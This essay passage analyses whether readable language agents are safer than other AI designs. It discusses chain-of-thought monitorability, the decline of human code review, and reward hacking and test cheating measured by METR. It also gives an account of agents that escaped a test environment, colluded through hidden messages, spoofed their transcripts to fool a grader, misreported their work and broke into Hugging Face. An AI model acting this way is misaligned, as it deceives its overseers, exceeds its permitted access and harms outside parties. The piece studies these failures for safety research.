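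A lack of suspicious text is much weaker evidence. Korbak and colleagues warn that a model can be misaligned without any visible malign reasoning. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) and coverage (whether the text includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). The party plan could do well on both and still not show why the model preferred calendars to a simple vote on the date.

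A new model's text can also reveal less than its predecessor's. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, says that the new model is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought and has more control over what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI as calling the change a "substantial decrease". *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* quotes the system card, OpenAI's technical report on the model, as saying that the tests included both ordinary conditions and conditions that encouraged the model to evade monitoring. Astra evaded OpenAI's monitors in some of the latter.

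OpenAI nevertheless considers Astra better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings could be true, since a model can misbehave less often while revealing less when it does. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, less revealing text would also lower the count. That possibility makes evidence from the model's actions especially valuable.

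OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' view that long reasoning has to pass through the text. That view holds only while models do such reasoning in words. Several experts in Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) feared that companies would move away from this.

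## Competitive pressure towards more autonomous and less readable systems

Writing out reasoning in words takes time and computing power, so a company that can do without it may gain an advantage over its rivals. Tool AI faced similar pressure to become more autonomous. Gwern's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives two reasons to expect agents to outcompete tools. Agents are worth more to their users, because a tool has to wait for a person to act. Agents also become more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own data, computation and experiments can learn more than one that doesn't.

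### People as the slow step

The argument about value relies on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Once people speed up one part of a process, the other parts take up most of the time, so speeding up that part further saves less and less time.

Suppose a job takes 100 hours, 10 of which a person spends reviewing the work. If an AI does the other 90 hours of work 50 times faster, that part takes 1.8 hours and the whole job takes 11.8, which is about 8.5 times faster than before. Making the AI another ten times faster would raise the overall speedup only to 9.8 times. But if the original AI also did the review 50 times faster, the job would take 2 hours.

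| Human review left in the job | Total time | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 11.8 hours | 8.5 times |
| 5 hours | 6.9 hours | 14.5 times |
| 2 hours | 4.0 hours | 25 times |
| None | 2.0 hours | 50 times |

These figures are invented, but they show why review might shrink gradually. A manager who halves review gets each job done about 70% faster, and can then make the same saving again.

The calculation assumes that the AI waits for a person to review each job before it starts the next. A company could instead hire more reviewers and let the AI keep working. It would then finish more jobs, though each would take as long as before and the reviewers would cost money. Delays also matter less in some businesses than in others. A drug trial that lasts for years loses little by waiting a week for an ethics committee. Delays matter much more in high-frequency trading, which is Gwern's example.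 If a person accounts for half the delay there, improving the algorithm can at most double the overall speed.

People can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves and used the program to check for blunders. Later, players mostly chose among moves the program suggested. According to Gwern, from around 2007 players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, including misclicks. Chess games have clear results, so players could find out when their own contributions had stopped helping. It is much harder for a company to tell whether its reviewers still improve legal advice or engineering plans, so it could drop them too early.

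Gwern accepts that regulation, fear of rare disasters and the possibility of many systems failing together may slow or stop the adoption of agents. The pressure to adopt them would remain, because customers want results. Drivers, for example, want directions only as a way to reach their destination.

### What happened to code review

Software companies have begun to face this choice. Programmers submit code changes as "pull requests", which colleagues traditionally check before adding them to the shared code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed. They reached the target in the tenth month, by which time the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests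 as AI-written.

The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people reviewing them grew to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many to handle, and automated reviewers took over much of the work.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A review containing a human-written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
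| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests without human review has grown faster than their percentage, because the total has also grown. For every 100 pull requests in the earlier period, there were 310 in the later one. About 11 of the 100 had no human review, compared with about 99 of the 310, a ninefold increase.

Quality didn't fall, as far as He and colleagues could measure. Developers didn't reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These coarse measures can miss defects, outages and code that is hard to maintain. But a company that sees no damage has little reason to restore the reviews, and the company's target counted completed pull requests without recording who had checked them.

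This was one firm with unusually generous access to AI tools, and He and colleagues regard its gains as closer to an upper limit than an average. Data from a larger group suggest that bugs increase when review doesn't keep up. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports figures from Faros AI on more than 10,000 developers. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests, but their review time rose by 91% and their bug count by 9%. Faros AI sells software for measuring engineering work, so its figures deserve some caution.

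Developers in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reported that the extra load can lead to fatigue and shallow or skipped reviews. Some people want to keep human reviewers accountable at every step, while others see them as the obstacle to faster work. The software company StrongDM takes the second view, and its instructions to its agents forbid human review of code.

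All this evidence concerns checking finished work, and reading an agent's plan might take less time than reading its code. Still, it is good evidence that people can lose their role in a process without any system resisting them.

### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's less familiar argument, about intelligence, is that a system that chooses its own data can learn from less of it. Suppose an engineer wants to find, to the nearest degree, the temperature between 0 and 1,000 at which a component fails. Each test shows only whether the component failed at one temperature. A system that learns from tests at random temperatures needs roughly 1,000 results to locate the failure point. A system that chooses its tests can try 500 degrees, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range, so it needs only about ten.

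Choosing its own actions also helps a program when existing records don't contain the cases it needs to learn from. A collection of random robot-arm movements may not include any successful grips, so a program that only studies the collection can't learn to grip. But a program that moves the arm can try its best guess, see how close it came and adjust. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games of Go, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which took it into positions that human players had never recorded.

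Human records also lack examples of very bad mistakes, because experts avoid making them. A Go network trained only on good players' games may respond badly to a foolish strategy it has never encountered. Gwern concludes that a tool may be safe in that it is not an agent, but unsafe because it fails outside routine use.

Gwern counts many other choices as actions. A network can choose which part of an image to examine closely or how long to work on a question. During training, software can select the most useful examples or search for a better network design. These choices improve performance, though they often make the system harder to build and more expensive to train. But most of them affect nothing outside the computer. Karnofsky's tool could make all of them and still only display a plan, so they are no reason to remove the person who approves the plan.

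The argument is stronger where learning requires experiments. Karnofsky would have the tool propose each experiment and wait for permission, which is easy for the ten temperature tests. If a laboratory ran 5,000 tests a day, each depending on the last result, nobody could approve them one by one without again slowing the work. People could instead approve a range of tests in advance, as with Drexler's bounded services, but they would miss whatever lies outside it.

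Commercial products can also learn from their effects on people. Gwern describes how YouTube adopted a recommendation program trained by reinforcement learning, replacing one that predicted the next video someone would watch. The new program's lead developer called this the site's largest single launch improvement in two years, because the program accounted for what happened after its recommendations. The gain came from scoring recommendations by their effect on viewers, and the same kind of scoring turns a harmless-looking route planner into a hidden agent.

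### Can an agent do whatever a tool can?

Gwern offers a "trivial proof" that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to behave as a tool by only reporting its conclusions, and it can do better than the tool when taking action helps.

This is correct for ideal systems, because adding options can't make the best available option worse. But developers have to train real systems with limited data and computing power. Gwern acknowledges that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and enough time for the benefits of exploring to outweigh the losses. A hospital with a small budget might get a better program for reading scans by spending it all on labelled scans than by also training the program to decide which scans to order.

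The proof also assumes that the agent will refrain whenever acting would do harm. An agent that reliably did so would already be safe, and the dispute is about whether people can build one. If an agent sometimes acts when it shouldn't, its extra options can make it worse than a tool, even though a perfect agent would be better.

Buyers may value a system's inability to act. A bank may want a fraud detector with no power to move money, so that neither a bug nor a criminal who takes control of the detector can empty an account. An agent that could move money but chose not to wouldn't offer the same protection. So the proof shows that agents could perform at least as well as tools, but not that every sensible buyer would choose them.

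### Racing for power, and Barak's reply

Some people told Karnofsky that developers would build agents to gain power quickly and get ahead of other teams. In *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, he replied that a programmer who did this would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety out of short-sighted greed, and would be unlikely to apply a theory of friendly AI, since that would also slow the project down. He concluded that the right response was security measures to prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

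That is a good answer to the Singularity Institute, which wanted to develop such a theory. It is a weaker defense of tool AI because, even on this answer, somebody would have to stop people from building agents. It also describes a reckless programmer making one dangerous decision, whereas the engineers in the study by He and colleagues were trying to keep up with a public target, and human review declined without anyone being reckless.

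A commenter on the objection compared agents to the atomic bomb, which scientists built once they knew it was possible. Another pointed out that nobody appears to have built a cobalt bomb or a weapon that could crack a planet, so people don't build everything they can imagine. This commenter admitted that such weapons need enormous infrastructure and political will. Once computers are powerful enough, building an agent might require only knowing how.

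The computer scientist Boaz Barak disputed a different part of Gwern's case in an online discussion. He agreed that agents are useful, that companies will build them and that people needn't always stay in the loop. But he argued that a system gets most of its intelligence from learning to predict fixed data. A model can take trillions of small training steps by predicting text, but it couldn't take that many if it had to act and wait for a reward each time. He estimated that prediction took up 99.9% of the computing power behind a model such as GPT-3.5, and called the result an "intelligence forklift". A small amount of further training then turns it into a chatbot or an agent.

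Language models have largely confirmed this. Most of their knowledge comes from text that people had written, not from experiments the models chose. This weakens Gwern's claim that a tool must be less intelligent than an agent, at least for knowledge that people have already written down. But Barak's 99.9% estimate was for an early model, and developers have since put much more effort into reinforcement learning.

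The size of the added layer also matters less than what it does, because a small amount of further training can determine what a model uses its knowledge for. In the same discussion, another participant replied that a predictor is very easy to turn into an agent, and that competition gives people a reason to do it. Barak didn't deny this, so his reply doesn't refute Gwern's argument about value.

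### How the pressure changes for language agents

Language agents already act without waiting for permission, so customers don't have to abandon the design to get autonomy. People can read an agent's plans while it works, without delaying it. If they must approve every plan first, the calculation about delay from review applies to language agents too.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect wide adoption because language agents are capable and easy to instruct, because people prefer systems they can understand, and because the agents' safety will attract investment.

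The reasons about ability and ease of use have held up well, but they apply to any agent that accepts English instructions, including one that plans entirely in a form nobody can read. Only the preference for explanations and the appeal of safety favour readable planning. Even then, customers may be content with a clear explanation of what an agent has done, which a model can write afterwards whether or not its planning was readable.

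Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that language agents may struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation. If reinforcement learners do better at these tasks, developers will have a reason to invest in reinforcement learning instead. Gwern's point about the robot arm is similar. A language agent can write "the gripper slips on wet boxes" in its memory, where people can read and correct it, but it would have much more trouble writing down the exact pressure and timing that make a grip work.

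Their solution is a mixed design, in which the agent keeps its goals and plans as sentences in a text file but uses reinforcement learning for narrow skills. In a warehouse, the file might contain the instruction "move the medical supplies first", while a trained module controls the fingers. People could still read the decisions that matter most. But it is difficult to keep the module narrow. If a module trained on the whole task of loading a lorry is faster than one that only controls the fingers, managers may let it decide the order of the boxes, and later which deliveries can wait. Each change moves a decision from the file into a neural network, where people can't easily read it, even though the product is still called a language agent.

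Competition also gives developers a reason to update the language model while the agent runs. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini rely on the model staying fixed when they argue that it couldn't store a secret plan. A warehouse agent that updated its network after every shift could improve at tasks it can't describe, but its network would change every day, so a safety test from Monday might not apply on Friday. Developers can reduce this problem by collecting experience centrally and releasing tested versions, as Drexler suggested for self-driving cars. Agents would then improve somewhat more slowly, since each would have to wait for the next release.

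### Reasoning without words

Research on "latent" reasoning, which takes place in lists of numbers inside the network, threatens readability more directly. A model that reasons in writing has to pass each step through a token, a short piece of text. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* (2026) describes an alternative in which the model feeds the list of numbers from its last layer straight back in as the next input. The model may then need far fewer steps to reach an answer.

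*What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains the attraction by how much information each step can carry. A token is one choice from a fixed vocabulary *V*, so it carries at most log₂|*V*| bits. A list of *d* numbers can carry up to *d* × *B* bits, where *B* is the number of usable bits in each. For example, a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, while 4,096 numbers with only one usable bit each can carry 4,096 bits, nearly 250 times as much. Text therefore forces the model to discard most of its internal state at every step. These figures measure capacity, not how much better the answers get.

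*The Latent Space* (2026), a survey of this research, describes further possible advantages. A model might explore several lines of reasoning at once, or use the same method for images as for language. A company interested only in cost and performance would have good reasons to try it.

Latent reasoning, in which a model's intermediate thoughts are lists of numbers instead of text, is also harder to teach. People can write out examples of good reasoning in words, but not the correct list of numbers for an intermediate thought. *Think in Latent, Explain in Language* treats this as a serious obstacle, along with the lack of any direct way to know what the model is thinking about, and proposes a method meant to address both. Written reasoning is easier for developers to teach and debug, so competition also gives them a reason to keep using it.

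Researchers disagree about how unreadable latent reasoning has to be. *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (2026) examines how the internal steps are structured, what they contain and how they affect the answer, and argues that the steps carry meaning that people can identify and steer. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) cites an experiment in which Ramjee examined the internal states of a model with a deliberately planted fault and detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned.

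These results are encouraging, but they depend on a different safeguard from the one Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe. Anyone who reads English can understand a language agent's file, whereas reading internal states requires a tool that researchers have built and tested. A fault that researchers planted may also be easier to find than one they don't know about. The main reason to expect an elaborate scheme to leave written traces is that long reasoning has to pass through text, and latent reasoning would remove that need.

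An agent could use latent reasoning and still keep its goal and finished plan in English. It would fit the usual description of a language agent, and its file might look the same as it does now. Competition could lead developers to build such agents, but the methods are still experimental, and it is too early to say how many products will adopt them.

### When developers accept a cost

OpenAI has sometimes given up performance or time for safety. For example, it says it hides a model's chain of thought from the automated graders that score the model's work in training. Graders that could read the reasoning would catch more cheating, but penalizing the cheating they found there might teach the model to cheat without writing about it. OpenAI therefore gives up useful feedback to keep the chain of thought informative.

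In August 2026 OpenAI also paused some internal work on its Astra model to add safeguards, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) reported. On 1 September the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity and needed stronger protections.

Later that month OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But it was less honest about what it had and hadn't done, and it sometimes went ahead without permission or used outside services when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between staying within the limits of a task and "laziness",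 or giving up at an obstacle. Customers want a persistent agent, but a persistent agent can become willing to ignore limits.

Cancelling the release cost OpenAI less than abandoning the whole project would have. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* says that OpenAI would use the same base model for later versions and reward the correct behaviour in further training. If Barak is right about where the computing power goes, the base model was the most expensive part to develop, and OpenAI kept it.

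OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes a fierce contest with Anthropic for business customers and notes that the release came days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. The timing doesn't prove that competition hurried OpenAI, but a company in that position may feel it has little time to lose.

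According to an OpenAI report quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. The new model was also more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports on its work. Thezvi thinks monitors that see both the model's text and its actions could still catch some sabotage attempts, but expects this to get harder.

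OpenAI held back a model because it deceived and exceeded its instructions, then released another whose reasoning was harder to monitor in some tests. These are only two decisions by one company, but they fit the idea that developers will make sacrifices to fix bad behaviour they can measure, yet may tolerate a gradual loss of readability.

### How widely developers would have to use the safe design

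Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's revised probabilities depend on developers mostly using language agents, and some illustrative arithmetic, which isn't theirs, shows how widely. Suppose that systems of the safe design carry no risk and that all others carry Carlsmith's 10%. If *s* is the share of cases in which developers use the safe design, the overall risk is

(1 − *s*) × 10%.

An overall risk of 0.05% requires *s* to be about 99.5%, and 1.9% requires about 81%. This share counts only agents whose text is a reliable guide to their behavior. An agent that plans in unreadable numbers doesn't count, even if it keeps a file of goals in English.

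It is generous to assume that the safe design carries no risk. If it carried a 1% risk, developers would have to use it in 90% of cases to achieve an overall risk of 1.9%, and an overall risk of 0.05% would be impossible even if everyone used it.

The formula also treats risk as proportional to the share of unsafe systems, and Carlsmith's figure is for the whole world, not a single product. The actual risk could be lower if safe agents help people detect and contain dangerous ones, as Drexler hoped his defensive services would, or higher if a single developer's system is enough to cause a catastrophe.

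Suppose there are ten leading developers, each decides independently, and one departure from the safe design is enough to bring back the full 10% risk. If each has a 95% chance of keeping to the design, the chance that all ten do is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, and the overall risk is about 4%. Each would need about a 98% chance of keeping to the design to get the risk down to 1.9%, and about a 99.95% chance to get it down to 0.05%.

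Real developers influence each other's decisions. If one gains customers by dropping readable reasoning, the others will have a stronger reason to follow. A law or an enforceable agreement could hold all of them to the same standard, whereas OpenAI's decision to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra applied only to OpenAI.

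## Safety that depends on training and use

A law that required companies to build language agents would have to define them. The simplest definition is a diagram of the scaffolding that shows a language model, a file of goals and plans, and the text that passes between them. Such a diagram leaves out how developers trained the model and how closely anyone monitors the agent at work, so two agents that fit it can behave quite differently.

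### One diagram, two models

Suppose a software company runs two coding agents on identical scaffolding. Each has the same goal in its file: "Make the program pass its tests, and don't change the tests." The first agent's model was trained only to predict text. The second agent's model started out the same, but its developers then trained it on thousands of programming jobs lasting several hours each, and rewarded it whenever the tests passed.

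Both agents receive a job with a faulty test that no correct program can pass. The text-only model will probably do what people in its training text tend to do, such as complain about the test or give up, though it might imitate the people who cheat. The other model has encountered faulty tests during training. If it once got past one by editing the test and nobody noticed, training rewarded it and made it more likely to do the same again.

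Some made-up numbers show how strong this pull can be. Say 20 of every 100 training jobs are impossible, and the model can do the other 80 honestly for one point each. An honest model scores 80, while a model that cheats whenever it is stuck scores 100. Developers can add graders that look for cheating. If the graders catch a share *d* of it and take off *k* points each time, cheating on an impossible job earns on average

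(1 − *d*) − *dk*,

which is positive as long as *d* is below 1/(1 + *k*). With a one-point penalty, cheating pays unless the graders catch at least half of it. A nine-point penalty lowers that to a tenth, but it also makes every false accusation expensive, so the model might learn to avoid perfectly good shortcuts. With either penalty, the cheating most likely to survive is whatever the graders tend to miss.

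### The training objection

Online commenters raised this problem when Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini posted their argument in 2023. One pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which OpenAI had already used on GPT-4, scores a model on much longer stretches of behaviour than the next word. In the commenter's view, this more or less informs the model that it will be the core of an agent, and a goal it learns there may generalize badly. Another expected developers to make their agents more powerful by training the models on hard tasks, and thought the agents would become more like AlphaGo as a result. AlphaGo's 37th move in a famous match looked like a mistake to live commentators but turned out to be pivotal. A language agent that could choose similarly unexpected actions outside a game might surprise the people who gave it its goal.

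If the commenters are right, part of the answer to reward misspecification no longer works. The user still gives the agent its goal in words, but someone had to choose a reward to train the model that reads those words. That person could make the same mistake that led a robot to flip Lego bricks.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini replied that a model trained to act as an agent and then "left to its own devices" is "something quite different from a language agent". They pointed the commenter to the Smallville architecture, because their argument requires only that some kinds of language agent are safer.

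That is a fair answer about a model with no scaffolding. But a company could put a model trained on long tasks into the Smallville program, where it would write Isabella's plans from the same memory stream. The architecture would be the same, so Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can't exclude this agent on the basis of its architecture. They also can't exclude all reinforcement learning, because Smallville ran on a version of ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. That training may be why Isabella agreed to so many suggestions.

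To keep the safety claim, they would have to add a condition about training, for instance that nobody has rewarded the model for its results on long tasks. The claim would then cover fewer real systems, since competition gives companies good reasons to reward models for those results. The first commenter similarly doubted that it would be easy to persuade people to use only the safer kind when an agent-trained model might work better.

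People could at least check such a condition. The requirements for Scientist AI already include a similar one, which forbids developers from choosing a version of the Predictor because of the effects of its answers. An inspector would need to see the training records to confirm this, because a diagram of the system wouldn't show it.

### Tools nobody checks and oracles rewarded for results

Karnofsky's tool avoids the training problem if programmers write its planning step themselves, but the tool is safe only while people keep reading its plans. Suppose a hospital uses a tool to plan its medicine orders, and 5 of every 1,000 plans would harm patients. A manager who reads every plan carefully catches 4 of those 5.

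Because bad plans are rare, the manager has about a 45% chance (0.996²⁰⁰) of reading the first 200 without finding one. The manager may then think it reasonable to read one plan in ten and approve the rest unread. This catches only 0.4 of the five harmful plans per thousand on average, so the number that go ahead rises from 1 to 4.6 per thousand, even though the program hasn't changed and still only displays plans.

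A better tool makes this more likely. If only 1 plan in 1,000 is harmful, the manager's chance of finding nothing wrong in the first 200 rises to about 82%. A heavy workload can have the same effect as trust, as it did at the software company whose reviewers couldn't keep up with AI-written code.

With an oracle, the change can come from training while the interface stays the same. The counterfactual oracle gives the bank a 5% chance of failing because its makers score only forecasts that nobody has read. If they found this wasteful and began scoring published forecasts too, they would be training the oracle to announce 98%, even though it would still sit in the same box and only answer questions. A company could do this without writing a new reward, by trying several versions on its customers and keeping the one whose published forecasts came true most often.

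Both changes can happen at once with a language agent. Its developers can train the model for results, and its users can stop reading the file.

### Cheating by a model that understands the task

METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had trouble estimating the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated so much. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR estimates this measure of ability by setting over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, then calculating the length of task that the model completes half the time.

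METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. It detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same scaffolding. In one task, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depends almost entirely on how one treats these attempts.

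| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust. Discarding the attempts left it with no data for several informative long tasks, so every attempt at those tasks must have involved cheating. A language agent's memory and plans are also supposed to be most useful on long tasks.

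The definition of cheating includes exploiting bugs as well as breaking rules, so some of the cheating may not have violated an explicit instruction. METR thinks the wording of prompts and tasks can also affect how often a model cheats, which makes the scaffolding part of the cause. METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish the post, but says the review changed none of its conclusions.

Even so, the result exposes a gap in the argument that a language agent told to win at *CoastRunners* would have no reason to circle the lagoon. A model that can find the hidden answer to a programming task probably understands the task very well, but its training may still have taught it that a passing score is what counts. Stating the goal in words lets the model understand it but doesn't ensure that the model will pursue it.

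### The Hugging Face incident

A much larger case followed within weeks. According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company was testing models in July 2026 on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to use a particular flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data, the "flag". OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure the models' full ability. The agents got out of the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

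In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the agents' conduct after six days of work at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased and very persistent research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

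OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but all the agents fetched software from the same internal store. An agent with an impossible task discovered that it could create folders there and used a folder's name to ask other agents for help. Others found the message and answered. About 1,200 agents then exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

The agents were clearly told to use only the intended flaw and warned that any other method would count as a failure. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flags without it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that an automated grader would check their transcripts and reject flags obtained that way. This led them to look for ways to fool the grader, and according to Wijk and colleagues, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI wasn't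 running any such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they had calculated.

The agents' written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they generally tended to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already active on the message board, over 90% quickly took part. At least one stayed out, reasoning that the activity was malicious. Some agents also ran experiments for the group that were likely to ruin their own tasks.

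The agents' behavior in those experiments is hard to predict from their instructions. Each agent had been working on one task, so someone applying folk psychology would have expected it to protect its chances of success. A person reading the message board would have made a better prediction, because the agents had written their requests and offers there.

These agents reasoned in words and acted through software tools. Unlike the characters in Smallville, they had no program that maintained a separate list of memories and plans. The incident is therefore a better test of how much readable text helps than of Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's exact design.

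### Habits learned in training

OpenAI traced several of the agents' habits to reinforcement learning. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It got into the place where the original was stored and copied it. In another, an agent had to make a social media post show a particular time, although the site had no way to set one. It took control of the machine and changed the time. Training rewarded both agents.

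OpenAI went back through the models' written reasoning and found that cheating had increased during the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one run, the agents also increasingly probed the computers around them. The overall rate of unauthorized messages between agents stayed about the same, but the more serious ones, such as those that shared data, became much more common.

OpenAI thinks the messages began because it had trained its models to work together through an official collaboration tool. The models learned that contacting other agents was useful, then did it where the tool wasn't available. This looks like goal misgeneralization in a model that understands English very well, much as Langosco's system kept collecting keys it didn't need.

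Impossible tasks gave the agents a strong reason to act on these habits. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's tests, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could reason for longer were also more likely to join the board. OpenAI wants agents to be persistent because hard problems require it, but a persistent agent also has plenty of time to find a way to cheat when a problem has no honest solution.

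This explanation comes from OpenAI alone. The agreed scope of the outside investigation excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to study that question after serious incidents, or at least to review the company's own work on it.

### What different instructions might have done

Another of OpenAI's findings counts in favour of safety by design. After the incident, OpenAI ran a model on ExploitGym with the scaffolding and standing instructions of its coding product, which encourage the model to stay within bounds. In preliminary experiments, this could reduce the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems to less than a hundredth of its earlier level. If the result holds up, general instructions in words can make a model much safer, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect. However, a specific rule about the intended flaw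 worked badly, so it is odd that a general request to stay within bounds would work so well.

A hundredfold reduction may also be too little for tests on this scale, since OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. If 10% of 20,000 agents would try to break into other systems under the lighter instructions, a hundredfold reduction would cut their number from 2,000 to 20. Even 20 may be too many, because in July a single agent found working passwords for Hugging Face accounts and posted them for all the others.

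Safety also depends on people using the safer settings. OpenAI deliberately left them out to find out what the models could do without them. Developers will often have similarly sensible reasons to leave them out, and a safety argument that assumes the product's settings are in use won't apply in the laboratory when they aren't.

### What people did with the readable record

The agents left readable evidence for two months before the attack. On 12 May, during training, one of them wrote a note that began "Agent seeks" and named a file it was looking for. Around 26 May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity, which staff traced to ExploitGym agents sending messages through the software store. The staff on call advised that the run didn't need to stop.

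On 4 July the agents' traffic disabled the store. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found a new way to leave messages. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The case for language agents depends on people being able to read a dangerous plan and stop it. At OpenAI, people had access to the text and could end the run. Some of them knew about the message board, but the leaders in charge of incident response didn't realize how significant it was, a problem that more readable agents wouldn't have solved.

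On 26 June, METR published its view that Sol's open misbehaviour was somewhat reassuring, because a company that notices cheating would probably also notice something worse. Agents first gained administrator's control of the software store the same day. METR was reassured partly by OpenAI's monitoring of models used inside the company, but OpenAI says its monitoring of written reasoning had focused on its staff's coding work, and much less on research runs like those involved in the attack.

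According to OpenAI, the monitor it now uses to read models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is believable, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI made the claim after studying the incident and learning what to look for. The June alarm also shows that an alert achieves little if nobody acts on it. Under OpenAI's new rules, staff who receive the most serious alerts are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This rule addresses the June mistake more directly than a better monitor does.

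The record was more useful to investigators afterwards. OpenAI had the transcripts all along, but it did not connect the break-in to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it. Once investigators knew where to look, they could trace messages to the agents that wrote them and find out which of them started the message board and why the others joined. They could hardly have learned as much from the agents' actions alone.

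The record was still very difficult to read. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The AI readers made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, and the AI reader's summary didn't make the deception clear. Sol had taken part in the attack, and Wijk and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

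Some of the text was hard to understand even in small amounts. The first message on the main board was `zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA`. Although it is mostly English, only someone who knew the task would see that the agent was stuck because the program never used the output of the flaw. The two August reports also disagree about the agents' motive. OpenAI writes that they were looking for solutions online, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they cared more about understanding the grader, since many were already confident that their tasks had no solution.

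The agents also tampered with the record. Because they expected a grader to read it, they developed a way to appear to run one command while running another. About 7% of the transcripts contain such false entries. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" seems to have printed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small experiments, but they point out that more skilful tampering would have been harder to find.

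The agents made much less effort to disguise their reasoning, even though a grader with the whole transcript could have read that too. Wijk and colleagues aren't sure why. One possibility they mention is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on their written reasoning, so the models may not have learned to account for graders reading it. If that is right, the most useful part of the record was readable because of a training decision, which a developer could reverse without changing the scaffolding.

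METR had already warned in June that a future model with far fewer visible faults might be more worrying than Sol. Further training might remove the misbehaviour, or it might teach the model to avoid the monitors. METR says that outsiders can't tell which has happened from ordinary pre-release testing and would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.
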